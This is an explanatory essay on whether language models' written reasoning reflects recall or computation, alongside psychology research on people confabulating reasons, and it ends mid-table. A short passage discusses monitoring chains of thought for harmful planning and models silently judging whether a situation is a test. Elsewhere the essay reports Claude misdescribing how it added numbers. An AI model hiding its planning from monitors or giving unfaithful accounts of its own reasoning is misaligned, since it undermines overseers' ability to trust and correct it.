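# Telling retrieved answers from reasoned answers when a language model explains itself

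## What separates a retrieved answer from a reasoned one?

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of writing to continue text, and it answers a question by continuing from it. Most current models also write out steps on the way to the answer, and readers tend to take those steps as an account of where the answer came from. That account may be right, but if the training text contained the same question and its answer, the model can draw the answer from memory and write steps that only look as if they had produced it. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people who explain their own choices, and several of the tests now used on models resemble theirs.

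### How a model writes

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it runs the question and anything it has already written through a stack of layers, each doing arithmetic on the output of the layer before. This is called a forward pass. The lists of numbers passed between layers are the internal activations, and they must hold any intermediate result that the model has not written down. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), on research into its Claude models, describes billions of computations for every word, following strategies that the model learned in training and that its developers cannot read directly.

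A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before it gives its answer. Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, date the discovery of its usefulness to around 2022, when a request to think step by step could lift accuracy on maths problems from around 20% to over 80%. It works because written tokens become input for later passes. *CausalFlip* (2026), a paper on causal judgment in language models, treats the whole output as one sequence z = [s; y], with s for the steps and y for the answer. Given a question x, the probability of that sequence is a product over its tokens:

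p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x, z₁) · p(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) · …

Every factor is conditioned on the question x as well as the earlier tokens, so the model can use the steps to produce its answer or ignore them and answer directly from the question. The architecture does not determine which it does.

Long calculations require written intermediate steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single pass has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot in general carry out a computation whose length grows with the problem. Writing down intermediate results gets around this limit. In an idealised analysis that the paper cites, a model that may write t(n) tokens for an input of length n can simulate any computation of t(n) steps.

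### Three origins of an answer

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting leaked test questions, uses the following school problem. Jack has a stack of 6 books that is 12 inches thick, and 80 pages make an inch. How many pages does each book have on average? The stack has 12 × 80 = 960 pages, so the average is 960 ÷ 6 = 160. The problem also has an altered twin with the same structure and difficulty but different numbers. In the twin, 5 books form a stack 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch, so the average is 1,350 ÷ 5 = 270.

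A model can arrive at 160 by recall. In that case, the question or a close copy of it appeared next to its answer in the training data, and training stored a link from the question to the answer. An answer produced through this link is a retrieved answer.

A language model can also work out an answer inside the network without writing any steps, which is called latent computation. From outside, this looks exactly like recall because only the question and the answer are visible.

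A model can also compute through its written steps. It writes "12 × 80 = 960", a later pass divides the 960 by 6, and the answer depends on that line being there. Both latent and written computation produce reasoned answers, because both involve inference from the question as posed, so a model that replies "160" with no working may still have reasoned.

The evidence for latent computation is good. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced it inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Anthropic's summary of that work, the model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the total and another computing its last digit. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then one of Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas representation for California, the answer changed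 to Sacramento. The swap would not have had this effect if the model had simply retrieved a stored link from the question to "Austin". Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, analyzed three mid-sized models and concluded that the models represent numbers along a helix and add by manipulating the helices for the two terms.

Tasks that rule out shortcuts make it easier to measure how much a model can do silently, without writing out its steps. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses networks in which several equally long branches lead out from a centre, and asks models for the first stop on the branch that ends at a named target. The branches look alike near the centre, so scoring above chance requires a chain of silent steps. A tiny model trained from scratch managed three steps, GPT-4o five after further training on the task, and GPT-5.4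 seven from a few examples in its prompt. When models could write out the search, they handled twenty steps easily.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured the same ability across 43 benchmarks in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, using the time each task takes a person. Without written steps, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes, and that time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Some of the questions test factual recall, so the figure doesn't measure computation alone. Still, the problem about Jack's books takes most people less than three minutes, and a current model could plausibly reach 160 without remembering the problem or writing any steps.

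### Whether the explanation is true

An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. Answers from any of the three origins can be explained faithfully or unfaithfully. For example, "I remember this one" is a faithful explanation of a retrieved answer.

| Origin of the answer | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | "I remember this one: 160." | "I multiplied 12 by 80 and divided by 6," when no such calculation took place |
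| Latent computation | For 36 + 59: "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately." | For 36 + 59: "I added 6 and 9 and carried the 1." |
| Written steps | "12 × 80 = 960, and 960 ÷ 6 = 160," when the answer depended on those lines | "I knew it by heart," after working it out on the page |

When researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it incorrectly said that it had carried the 1, as schools teach. Anthropic suggests this happens because a model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do arithmetic internally without that guidance. If that is right, a model can give a false account of this kind without intending to mislead.

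A post-hoc explanation is one written for an answer that was already fixed, however the model produced it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, call such an answer "pre-committed". "Post-hoc" describes only when the explanation was written, so a post-hoc explanation can still be true. Suppose the network silently multiplies 12 by 80 and divides by 6 to get 160, then writes down those two operations. Its explanation is post-hoc but faithful. The same explanation would be unfaithful if the network had recalled 160 from memory.

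Checking the arithmetic doesn't show where the answer came from either. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from validity, which means the steps are correct and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. The two lines about Jack's books are valid whether a model recalled the answer, computed it silently or needed the lines to reach it, and it could print the same lines in all three cases.

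Scores don't show the difference either. Lan and colleagues found that models allowed to write out their reasoning did equally well on original questions and altered versions, even when the originals had been in the training data. A model that can solve a problem by writing out the steps gets it right whether or not it remembers the answer, so a correct result doesn't show whether it used memory. A mismatch between the steps and the answer is more informative. If a model writes "12 × 80 = 980" and then answers 160, the answer probably did not come from that line.

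### Two causal orders

The competing accounts differ in what depends on what:

- Steps-first: question → steps → answer
- Answer-first: question → answer → steps

The arrows show dependence, not the order of words on the page, since the steps may come before the answer in both cases. To tell the two orders of dependence apart, researchers have to change something and see what else changes. Here is what to expect for Jack's books under each origin.

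| Origin of "160" | Steps removed | Another answer, say 175, put in its place | Altered twin, no steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (answer-first) | 160 survives | New steps bend towards 175 | 160 again, or a wrong guess |
| Latent computation (answer-first) | 160 survives | New steps bend towards 175 | 270 |
| Written steps (steps-first) | 160 is lost | The steps still lead to 160 and clash with 175 | No reliable answer; 270 once steps are allowed |

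Removing the steps and swapping the answer provide evidence about the causal order of the steps and the answer. Neither test can distinguish recall from latent computation, which give the same results in both columns, so distinguishing them requires changing the question.

A model that used its written steps may still be able to work out the answer internally when they are removed, so an unchanged answer shows only that the steps were unnecessary. Cox and colleagues point out that giving a model false steps is a different test, because a misleading argument can change an answer the model had already reached. On one of their tasks, models seldom needed the steps to answer but often followed wrong ones.

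Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, drew a fuller set of diagrams relating the instruction (the task description and wording around a question), the steps and the answer. In a "causal chain", the steps alone determine the answer. In a "common cause", the instruction drives both the steps and the answer, with no link between them, and the steps explain a belief the model already held. In "full connection", the answer depends on both the instruction and the steps, while in "isolation" it depends on neither.

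*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to newer models trained to reason at length and likens isolation to memorising. The pattern doesn't establish that much, because an answer computed silently from the numbers in the question would also stay the same when the instruction or the steps changed. Bao and colleagues had said only that answers in this pattern come directly from the question or at random. Fu and colleagues expect most real behaviour to be a mixture of reasoning and explaining, which seems the safer view, since an answer can depend partly on the steps and partly on something already present before them.

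### An early answer need not be a memorised one

Several kinds of test can detect a model's answer before the model has written its steps. Both recall and latent computation can produce an answer this early, so the timing alone doesn't show that the model remembered it.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested this on school maths problems in 11 languages. They kept only the problems that a model could answer correctly with no written steps, then changed one number in each so that the solution should change. A model relying only on recall would have given the old answer nearly every time. The old answer typically came back in about 30% of cases, and even that overstates recall, because around a tenth of the edited problems still had the same solution. The test counted only old answers, so the other 70% include both wrong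 answers and correct new ones. Some of the answers given without written steps were probably recalled, but most seem not to have been.

### Degrees of recall

So far, "recall" has meant a stored link between one question and its answer, but what a model retains from training can be more or less specific. For Jack's books, it could have at least three levels of specificity.

The most specific thing a model can retrieve is the answer to a problem it has seen before in the same words. Researchers can test for verbatim memory by giving a model the beginning of a training text and checking whether it reproduces the rest. A model that fails this test may still have retrieved its answer. *FictionalQA* (2025), a study of how models pick up invented facts, reports that models very often learn a fact without memorising any document that states it.

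Lan and colleagues reworded the problem about Jack's books so that Maria has a pile of tomes, with the same thickness, pages per inch and number of volumes, and the answer is still 160. A model trained on Maria's problem can retrieve the answer to Jack's because it has linked the answer to the question's meaning. Liu and colleagues also reworded their problems, and they took continued success, typically above 70% without steps, as evidence of real reasoning. That success is evidence against memory for exact wording, but not against memory that survives rewording. When Lan and colleagues deliberately trained models on reworded test questions, an advantage on the originals remained, so success after the numbers are changed is better evidence of reasoning.

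The loosest level is the solution template. A model that has seen thousands of problems about stacks of books may have retained "multiply thickness by pages per inch, divide by the number of books" without retaining any particular answer. It will get 270 for the altered twin. That answer is reasoned because it follows from the numbers in the question, though the reasoning is routine. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen 3 such problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may need real search to solve the next problem, while for the second, solving it can be closer to muscle memory, which they would not call reasoning at all.

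Every reasoned answer contains some recall. The Dallas question combined two remembered facts, and a model may remember that 12 × 8 is 96 instead of calculating it. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) places fact retrieval and arithmetic on a continuum between reciting a passage and reasoning afresh. Steps in a written chain of thought can also be recalled. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scores each token for the influence of memorised material, and the scores were higher on applied maths than on simple tasks such as counting. An answer is retrieved when the model produces it from a remembered link between that question and that answer.

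### Who needs the distinction

The difference between a retrieved answer and a reasoned one matters to anyone who reads benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and people use the score to predict how a model will do on other questions. Retrieved answers raise the score without improving the model's performance on those other questions.

People who monitor written reasoning worry more about latent computation than about memory. Companies and safety researchers read chains of thought to catch a model planning something harmful, which works only to the extent that the model has to write out its planning. Xu and colleagues found a low limit on the depth of latent computation, which they consider encouraging for this kind of oversight. Ward and colleagues are more cautious, saying that three minutes' worth of silent work might be enough for a model to judge whether a situation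 looks like a test, though probably not to make a long and complex plan.

Ordinary users face this problem whenever they ask a model why it gave an answer. If a user only wants Jack's page count, it doesn't matter whether the model remembered the 160 or worked it out. The difference matters if the user takes the neat working as a sign that the model could also solve the problem with 15 inches and 5 books, because the working cannot show that.

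## How have psychologists caught people inventing reasons for their answers?

People readily explain their choices, and a listener usually can't check the explanation. An experimenter can check it if they know something the person doesn't about where the answer came from. In some experiments, researchers influence a choice in a way that nobody would think to mention. In others, they give people an answer, openly or secretly, and ask them to justify it.

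### Choosing between identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe the best-known experiment of the first kind in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Posing as consumer researchers, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

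Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation consult a theory about what makes someone like a pair of stockings, rather than looking back at what went on in their minds. Knit, sheerness and weave are plausible reasons, and a place on a table isn't. People take many of these theories from their culture, and the theories are often right, so an explanation produced this way can be true, just as an outsider's guess can be.

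Another of their experiments is closer to the case of a retrieved answer. Students memorised a list of word pairs, including "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent. Those who had learned the pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, learning the pairs doubled the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers, but these reports corresponded poorly to the actual effect. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for one, 2.4 times as many students reported an influence as had probably been affected.

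People don't make up reasoning for everything they remember. Nisbett and Wilson repeat an example from the psychologist George Miller, in which someone gives their mother's maiden name at once and, when asked how they came up with it, can only say that it just came to them, which is a faithful explanation of a retrieved answer. This may be because people are expected to have reasons for their preferences and judgments, but not for knowing a name.

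If people explain their answers by applying common theories, an outsider with the same theories should be able to explain them just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application. Women read a file about a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. Versions of the file differed in five details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged her on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each judgment. Other people, who never saw the file, said how such details would generally affect their judgments.

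For judgments of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects of the details, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For the other three qualities, the readers' reports had almost no relation to the real effects (−0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility), and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a highly accurate report is no evidence of self-observation if an outsider can match it. Researchers now use the same comparison to look for privileged access in language models, which is knowledge of one's own process beyond what an observer could infer.

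Nisbett and Wilson admitted several weaknesses in their experiments. The hidden influence was often only one of several causes, so a student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have named a real one. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have made them look silly. The questions also came after the choice, and people might explain their choices more accurately if someone interrupted them while they were choosing or trained them to pay attention.

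*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking study, makes the more basic objection that sceptics have mistaken the causes of a mental process for the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. On this view, a shopper could know that she had looked at each pair in turn and chosen the last without knowing what made it seem best. The reply also argues that the sceptics confuse introspection with other mechanisms, such as reasoning about a decision or remembering it.

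The first objection limits what the stocking study can show about introspection, but it matters less for judging whether a stated reason was the real one. "The weave was finer" is a claim about what caused the preference, and a finer weave can't explain a preference among four identical pairs.

### Justifying an answer supplied by someone else

In *Rationalization in a Reasoning Task*, Evans and Wason (1976) gave separate groups of people the same reasoning problem, told each group that a different solution was correct, and asked everyone to justify the solution they had received. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution it was, and they were generally very confident that their reasons were correct. The solutions could not all be right, so some of these people were confident in their reasons for a wrong answer.

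This is the closest human counterpart to giving a language model an answer and asking for the steps. For the problem about Jack's books, researchers would tell one group that the answer is 160 and another that it is 175, then ask both to show how to get there. Most people would probably see that 175 is wrong because the arithmetic is so easy, so the test needs a problem whose answer is harder to check.

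Evans and Wason were testing their own "dual process" theory, which separates the thinking that produces an answer from the justification people give for it. The theory predicts that people's accounts of their own reasoning are essentially rationalisations, and the result is consistent with that. It is weaker evidence about how people explain their own answers, because these participants were justifying someone else's solution and so had no process of reaching it to report. The experimenter had also told them the solution was correct, which gave them a sensible reason to look for arguments in its favour. The experiment does show that a person can argue confidently for an answer without having used that argument to reach it.

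### Swapping a choice in secret

To find out whether people also do this for answers they believe to be their own, a group at Lund University in Sweden borrowed a card trick. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues published the experiment in 2005, and Johansson (2006), in *Choice Blindness*, reprints it with further studies. It works as follows:

1. The experimenter holds up two photographs of women's faces. A second card, hidden behind each photograph, shows the other woman.
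2. The participant points to the face they find more attractive.
3. The experimenter lowers the photographs and slides the hidden card across the table, covering the original with a sleeve.
4. The participant picks up the card, which shows the face they rejected, and immediately explains why they chose it.

Each person saw 15 pairs, and the experimenter swapped three of them. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once. Counting every swap they picked out in an interview afterwards raised the total to 26% at most. People missed swaps about as often in the set of pairs where the two women looked less alike, which independent raters gave an average similarity of 3.4 out of 10.

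The stocking study shows the effect of position only in the totals, because some people would have taken the rightmost pair anyway. When the cards are swapped, we know that each person is holding one they did not choose. One man said he liked earrings, which only the woman he had rejected was wearing. About 13% of the reasons given on swapped trials were like this, and they are the clear cases of confabulation. Another 11% could only have been about the face the person had chosen, such as "because she was smiling", said while looking at a solemn woman. Many of the others, such as praise for the shape of a face, could have applied to either.

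Three raters who didn't know which choices had been swapped found the reasons people gave for swapped choices just as emotional, detailed and certain as the reasons for real ones. Johansson and his colleagues raised the possibility that people invent their reasons for real choices too, and that truthful reporting is the exception that needs proof.

The method also works on opinions. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2012 study in which people rated their agreement with moral statements, for example that it is morally reprehensible to do something that might harm the innocent. The experimenters used sleight of hand to reverse some of the statements, so that a person who had agreed with this one now appeared to think such an action permissible. More than half of the participants often missed the change and gave coherent, detailed arguments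 for the opposite of their original view. Researchers have since swapped political opinions, financial decisions and, in 2026, the choices of people who rate text written by AI.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Trouche and colleagues tested how closely people examine their own arguments by presenting one as someone else's. They gave 237 people five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked for an answer and an argument for each. The participants then saw the problems again, with an answer and argument supposedly from someone else, and could change their answers. For one problem, the researchers told participants they had given a different answer and presented their real answer and argument as the other person's. A second experiment, with 174 people, added an opening round of quick, intuitive answers.

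| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the swap (excluded) | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument, among the rest | 56% | 58% |
| … when it supported a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| … when it supported the right answer | 41% | 43% |

About half of the participants noticed the swap and were excluded, so the rejection rates come from only 108 people in the first experiment and 86 in the second. Those who had solved the problem correctly noticed more often, so the remaining group had a larger share of wrong answers and of arguments that deserved rejection. If right answers had been as common in this group as among all participants, the 56% in the first experiment would have been only slightly lower, at about 52.5%.

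People rejected the bad arguments much more often than the good ones, so they could evidently see flaws that they had missed, or not looked for, when they wrote the arguments. Some may have rejected the argument only out of loyalty to the answer on the screen, which they took for their own, but loyalty can't be the whole explanation because it would apply equally to good and bad arguments.

In the first round of the second experiment, only 23 of 164 people changed their quick answer when they had to argue for it, and those 23 gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones. Most people settled on an answer before writing their argument for it, although some of the arguments may still have faithfully described how they reached it.

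### Did people really miss the swaps?

Choice blindness experiments usually count a swap as undetected when the participant says nothing about it. But a person might notice and keep quiet, out of politeness or because they suspect they made the mistake themselves. Johansson thought this unlikely. In his earlier computer versions of the task, 85% of the people who reported no swap said they would have noticed one, which would be odd if they were hiding that they had. Many were also visibly surprised when they learned about the swaps.

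A replication in Singapore suggested that even more people might notice a swap without saying so at the time. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, swapped faces on a computer screen, and their 32 participants reported 16.9% of the swaps at once, close to the 13% in the original study. More than a third of the participants reported at least one swap as it happened, and 75% had mentioned the swaps by the end, after a general question about problems with the task. When the researchers described the trick and said that only some participants had experienced it, 81% believed they had. Taya and colleagues warn that some of these later reports may have been guesses.

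Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for a way to detect whether people noticed a swap without relying on what they chose to say. Pupils widen when something surprises a person, so the researchers measured participants' pupils as they looked at a picture they had supposedly chosen. The two experiments had 64 participants in total. The first used colour photographs and the second black-and-white faces, and each included eight swaps in 30 trials. Participants saw the picture for five seconds before they had to explain their choice.

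People's pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, even when they went on to explain the choice without objecting. When people in the first experiment looked through the pictures afterwards, they picked out 83% of the swaps they had not objected to. Ten of the 41 participants never objected during the task, and nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One of them exclaimed at the first two swaps that they hadn't chosen that picture, and then gave reasons for choosing it.

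The evidence is weaker for the swaps that matter most, which people reported neither at the time nor later. In the first experiment, the pupil data for these swaps came from only 11 people and 16 trials, and the widening was not statistically significant. It was significant in the second experiment, which had usable pupil data from 21 people. But a wider pupil doesn't prove that the person knew about the swap. An earlier eye-tracking study found the same widening and attributed it to mental effort without awareness. Grassi and colleagues prefer their own reading because so many of their participants said they had noticed.

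Their participants also objected to more than half of the swaps straight away, compared with 13% in the card version. A wrong picture on a screen could be due to a computer malfunction or a mistaken key press, but there is no such ordinary explanation for a wrong card that someone has just watched cross the table. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to experiments with card tricks, though they see no reason why silent detection should occur only on computers. Their study shows that it isn't safe to assume every silent participant was fooled, but it doesn't establish how many of the original participants noticed the swaps.

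Forgetting is another possible explanation. If people no longer remember what they chose, they have nothing to compare the swapped item with. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, on a scale from 1 to 10. They then showed each person their ratings, with three of them changed by three points. The participants objected to 40.5% of the altered ratings. Later, the researchers revealed that they had changed some ratings and asked people to recall the originals.

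People recalled the exact original for 52% of the alterations they had objected to and 43% of those they had let pass, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. They gave the false rating as their own in only about 3% of cases. So people could often remember their real answer even after they had justified a false one. Sagana and colleagues conclude that forgetting can't fully explain why people missed alterations. But they counted only objections made during the task, so people may have noticed some of the "missed" alterations and said nothing, which would also produce this result.

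The earlier computer studies suggest that a swap can affect memory more strongly. In one, Johansson asked 20 students to rate each face for attractiveness immediately after the swap. In a later memory test, they correctly identified their original choice for 33% of the undetected swaps, compared with 92% of the ordinary trials. Rating the wrong face as their own choice may have helped fix it in memory.

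Research on political opinions also suggests that people retain some awareness of their real answers. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran two experiments around Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In the first, magicians posing as researchers altered the questionnaires of 56 people in Buenos Aires and asked them to justify some of the answers. Participants detected 40% of the alterations and attributed the discrepancies to their own mistakes. They were much more likely to notice a change to a strongly held opinion than to a weak one. None changed their voting intention, although altered answers had changed some voters' intentions in an earlier Swedish study.

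The second experiment was online, and 2,472 people completed the version with altered answers. Each person saw four of their own answers again, two of which had been moved to the opposite side of the scale. They rated their confidence in each answer and said whether they wanted to change it. They left 55% of the altered answers unchanged. Their average confidence in these was 74.2 out of 100, compared with 80.4 for real answers that expressed a similar strength of agreement. Johansson's raters had found no difference in certainty between reasons for real and swapped choices, but they were judging a much smaller set of spoken remarks and could easily have missed a six-point difference.

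Rieznik and colleagues call this drop "unconscious detection of self-deception". The data don't show that the detection was unconscious, because people who noticed the change but didn't correct it would also count as not having detected it. The drop may not involve detection at all. Someone could feel less sure of an answer that goes against their own leaning just from reading it and thinking about the issue again. In either case, the original opinion was still affecting what people said about the false answer.

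### From swapped choices to ordinary ones

These experiments show that people can give fluent reasons for an answer they did not reach, even if some of them noticed the swap and said nothing. In the first experiment by Grassi and colleagues, eight of the ten people who never objected said that they had given reasons for choosing pictures they hadn't chosen. But if they knew about the swap at the time, they were playing along, and we learn little from their reasons about whether people are mistaken about their own minds.

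The similarity between reasons for swapped and real choices is limited evidence that people may also invent reasons for ordinary choices. The raters compared the reasons mainly on emotion, detail and certainty, and a true account can match an invented one on all three. Also, after an ordinary choice, the person is holding a photo of the face they picked, and whatever attracted them to it is still there to describe, whereas after a swap they are holding a photo of a different face. Even if they honestly try to say what is attractive about that face, their explanation of the choice will be false.

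In the original experiment, about one in nine of the reasons people gave on swapped trials described the face they had chosen, not the one in front of them, so their real choice still had some influence on their explanations. The experiments therefore don't show that people usually invent their reasons, and in some tasks people can describe quite accurately how they reached an answer.

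## When can people say correctly how they reached an answer?

People's reports are easiest to check in mental arithmetic, where psychologists ask people whether they remembered an answer or worked it out, as we would like to ask a language model. Most adults do both. They may know 3 + 3 by heart but work out 9 + 7 by adding 10 and 7 and subtracting 1.

### Remembered or worked out?

Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, followed a common procedure with 90 students in Geneva. The students solved every sum from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9 aloud. After each one they described how they had solved it and, with the help of examples, put it in one of four categories:

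- Retrieval: the answer comes to mind spontaneously.
- Counting: for 7 + 4, counting up four from 7.
- Decomposition: for 7 + 4, going to 10 first and then adding 1.
- Transformation: for 9 + 7, working out 10 + 7 and subtracting 1.

They reported retrieving the answers to 97% of doubles such as 3 + 3, 80% of other sums up to 10, and 24% of larger ones.

Some reports of how a person reached an answer are hard to classify as memory or reasoning. In *Symbolic Number Ordering and its Underlying Strategies Examined Through Self-Reports*, Dubinkina, Sella and Reynvoet (2021) asked 16 students whether sets of three digits were in order and how they could tell. An independent rater mostly agreed with the researchers about which reports described memory and which described comparing or calculating. They disagreed mostly about reports that mixed the two, in which a student compared the digits and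 then added that they had simply recognised the order.

The usual check on these reports is response time, because working through steps takes longer than recalling an answer. In a 1972 study by Groen and Parkman, first-graders took about 410 milliseconds longer for each extra unit in the smaller number, which is consistent with counting up from the larger one. In Geneva, 51 students reported retrieving nearly all the small sums. Over the full set of sums, they averaged 907 milliseconds on those they said they had remembered and 1,407 on those they said they had worked out. The students were timed a week before they were asked about strategies, so the question can't have affected their times, but they may have solved the same sum differently the second time.

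Response times alone can't rule out the kind of guesswork that Nisbett and Wilson suspected. Anyone can guess that people remember 2 + 3 but work out 8 + 7, and large sums do take longer to answer. A student who knew nothing about their own thinking could therefore give reports that matched the timings fairly well.

Grabner and De Smedt (2012), in *Oscillatory EEG Correlates of Arithmetic Strategies*, describe an earlier experiment in which they recorded electrical activity from the scalps of adults solving small and large additions and subtractions. After each problem, they asked whether the person had retrieved the answer or used a procedure. Other research had linked retrieval from memory to a stronger theta rhythm, at about 3 to 6 cycles per second. Among the large problems, theta rose more on those that people said they had remembered than on those they said they had calculated. Problem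 size made no difference to the recordings when the reported strategy was the same. The reports therefore contained information about brain activity that could not be inferred from problem size alone.

To check that theta accompanies retrieval, Grabner and De Smedt had twenty students practise ten multiplications of the type 13 × 6 at home, seeing each one with its correct answer 30 times over two days. The next day, theta rose more on these problems than on new ones of the same difficulty. The training gave the researchers a reason to expect retrieval that didn't depend on the students' own reports. The same thing happened when students memorised the number of faces on drawings of solid shapes, so the rhythm isn't specific to arithmetic. Children show the same pattern. In *Oscillatory electroencephalographic patterns of arithmetic problem solving in fourth graders*, theta rose by 22.0% on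 retrieval problems and 11.1% on problems solved by a procedure.

Asking people how they solved a problem can still change how they solve it. Uittenhove and colleagues left the question until the second session because Kirk and Ashcraft (2001), in *Telling stories*, had found that collecting reports changes people's strategies. Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003), in *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, had 64 adults solve single-digit multiplications and told them to be fast on some and accurate on others. These instructions influenced the less fluent adults the most.

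This makes it harder to learn how often people normally retrieve answers, but it doesn't make the reports false. Someone who is told to be careful may count out a sum they would usually remember, then correctly say that they counted. If the instructions changed only what the person said, the report would be false, and they would claim to have calculated an answer that came as fast as a remembered one.

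### Counting too fast to notice

People may also calculate so quickly that it feels like remembering. Fayol and Thevenot found a hint of this in a 2012 experiment, summarised by Uittenhove and colleagues. People solved additions and subtractions faster when the plus or minus sign appeared 150 milliseconds before the numbers, but seeing a multiplication sign early didn't help. Fayol and Thevenot suggested that the plus sign starts a procedure for adding, whereas people mostly remember their multiplication tables and have no procedure to start.

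The 51 Geneva students provided a more direct test. All had reported retrieving the answer to every sum of two different numbers from 1 to 4. Yet their answers took about 45 milliseconds longer for each unit added to either number, rising from 720 milliseconds for 2 + 1 to 918 for 4 + 3. The increase was steeper for students with less working memory, at 70 milliseconds per unit in the lowest third and 29 in the highest. For slightly larger sums such as 3 + 6, response times didn't rise with the size of the numbers.

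Uittenhove and colleagues concluded that the students had solved the smallest sums by counting very fast, perhaps along a mental number line, rather than by retrieving the answers. They think this works only up to 4 because attention can hold about four items at once. The counting would take a fraction of a second, and the person would be aware only of the result. If so, a student who says "I remembered that 3 + 2 is 5" is giving a sincere but unfaithful explanation of a latent computation.

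Other researchers think the students were right. Chen and Campbell argued in 2018 that similar sums interfere with each other in memory, which could slow the retrieval of some. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, replied that interference should have slowed the other small sums in the same way but didn't. They also objected that their critics had left out sums to 9 and 10, which fit the interference account badly.

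Brain recordings have not settled whether people retrieve the answers to very small additions or count quickly. *Fact retrieval or compacted counting in arithmetic* (2022) compared these additions with very small multiplications, whose answers nearly everyone agrees people retrieve. The brain activity of 40 adults was more alike than different on the two, which favours retrieval. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* supports fast counting. It found that the size of very small sums had a stronger effect on a brain region associated with calculation as children got older, whereas a switch to memory should have weakened that effect.

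When people say they remembered an answer, their report is weaker evidence of how they reached it than when they say they calculated it, at least for answers that come within a second. Someone who says "I counted" has usually noticed some steps, but someone who says "I remembered" may simply not have noticed any.

### Weighing up homes and films

Most of the choices in the previous section were matters of preference, with no right answer and often no obvious series of steps. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people can accurately explain these choices too. They ran five studies with 1,144 people in total. In three, people made choices and explained them, and in the other two, different people watched those choices and tried to explain them.

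Each person who made choices saw 100 pairs of options. The options were imaginary homes to rent in two studies and real films in the third, where people had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also said whether they had used any of three shortcuts: deciding on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they considered, or noting only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much.

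To find out how people had really chosen, Morris and colleagues fitted mathematical models to the choices. In the fullest model, the value of option A is the sum of its scores a₁ to a₉ on the nine attributes, each multiplied by a weight:

V(A) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

The probability of choosing A over B then depends on the difference in value:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[V(A) − V(B)]))

β measures how consistently the person picks the option they value more. A computer finds the weights that best fit the person's 100 choices. Each shortcut restricts the model. Deciding on a single attribute, for example, sets eight of the weights to zero. Combining the shortcuts gives six possible methods. When Morris and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated people whose weights they knew, it recovered the weights almost perfectly. Only 40% of the real participants used the full method. Earlier research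 had assumed that everyone did, so it probably misjudged how well people understood their own choices.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
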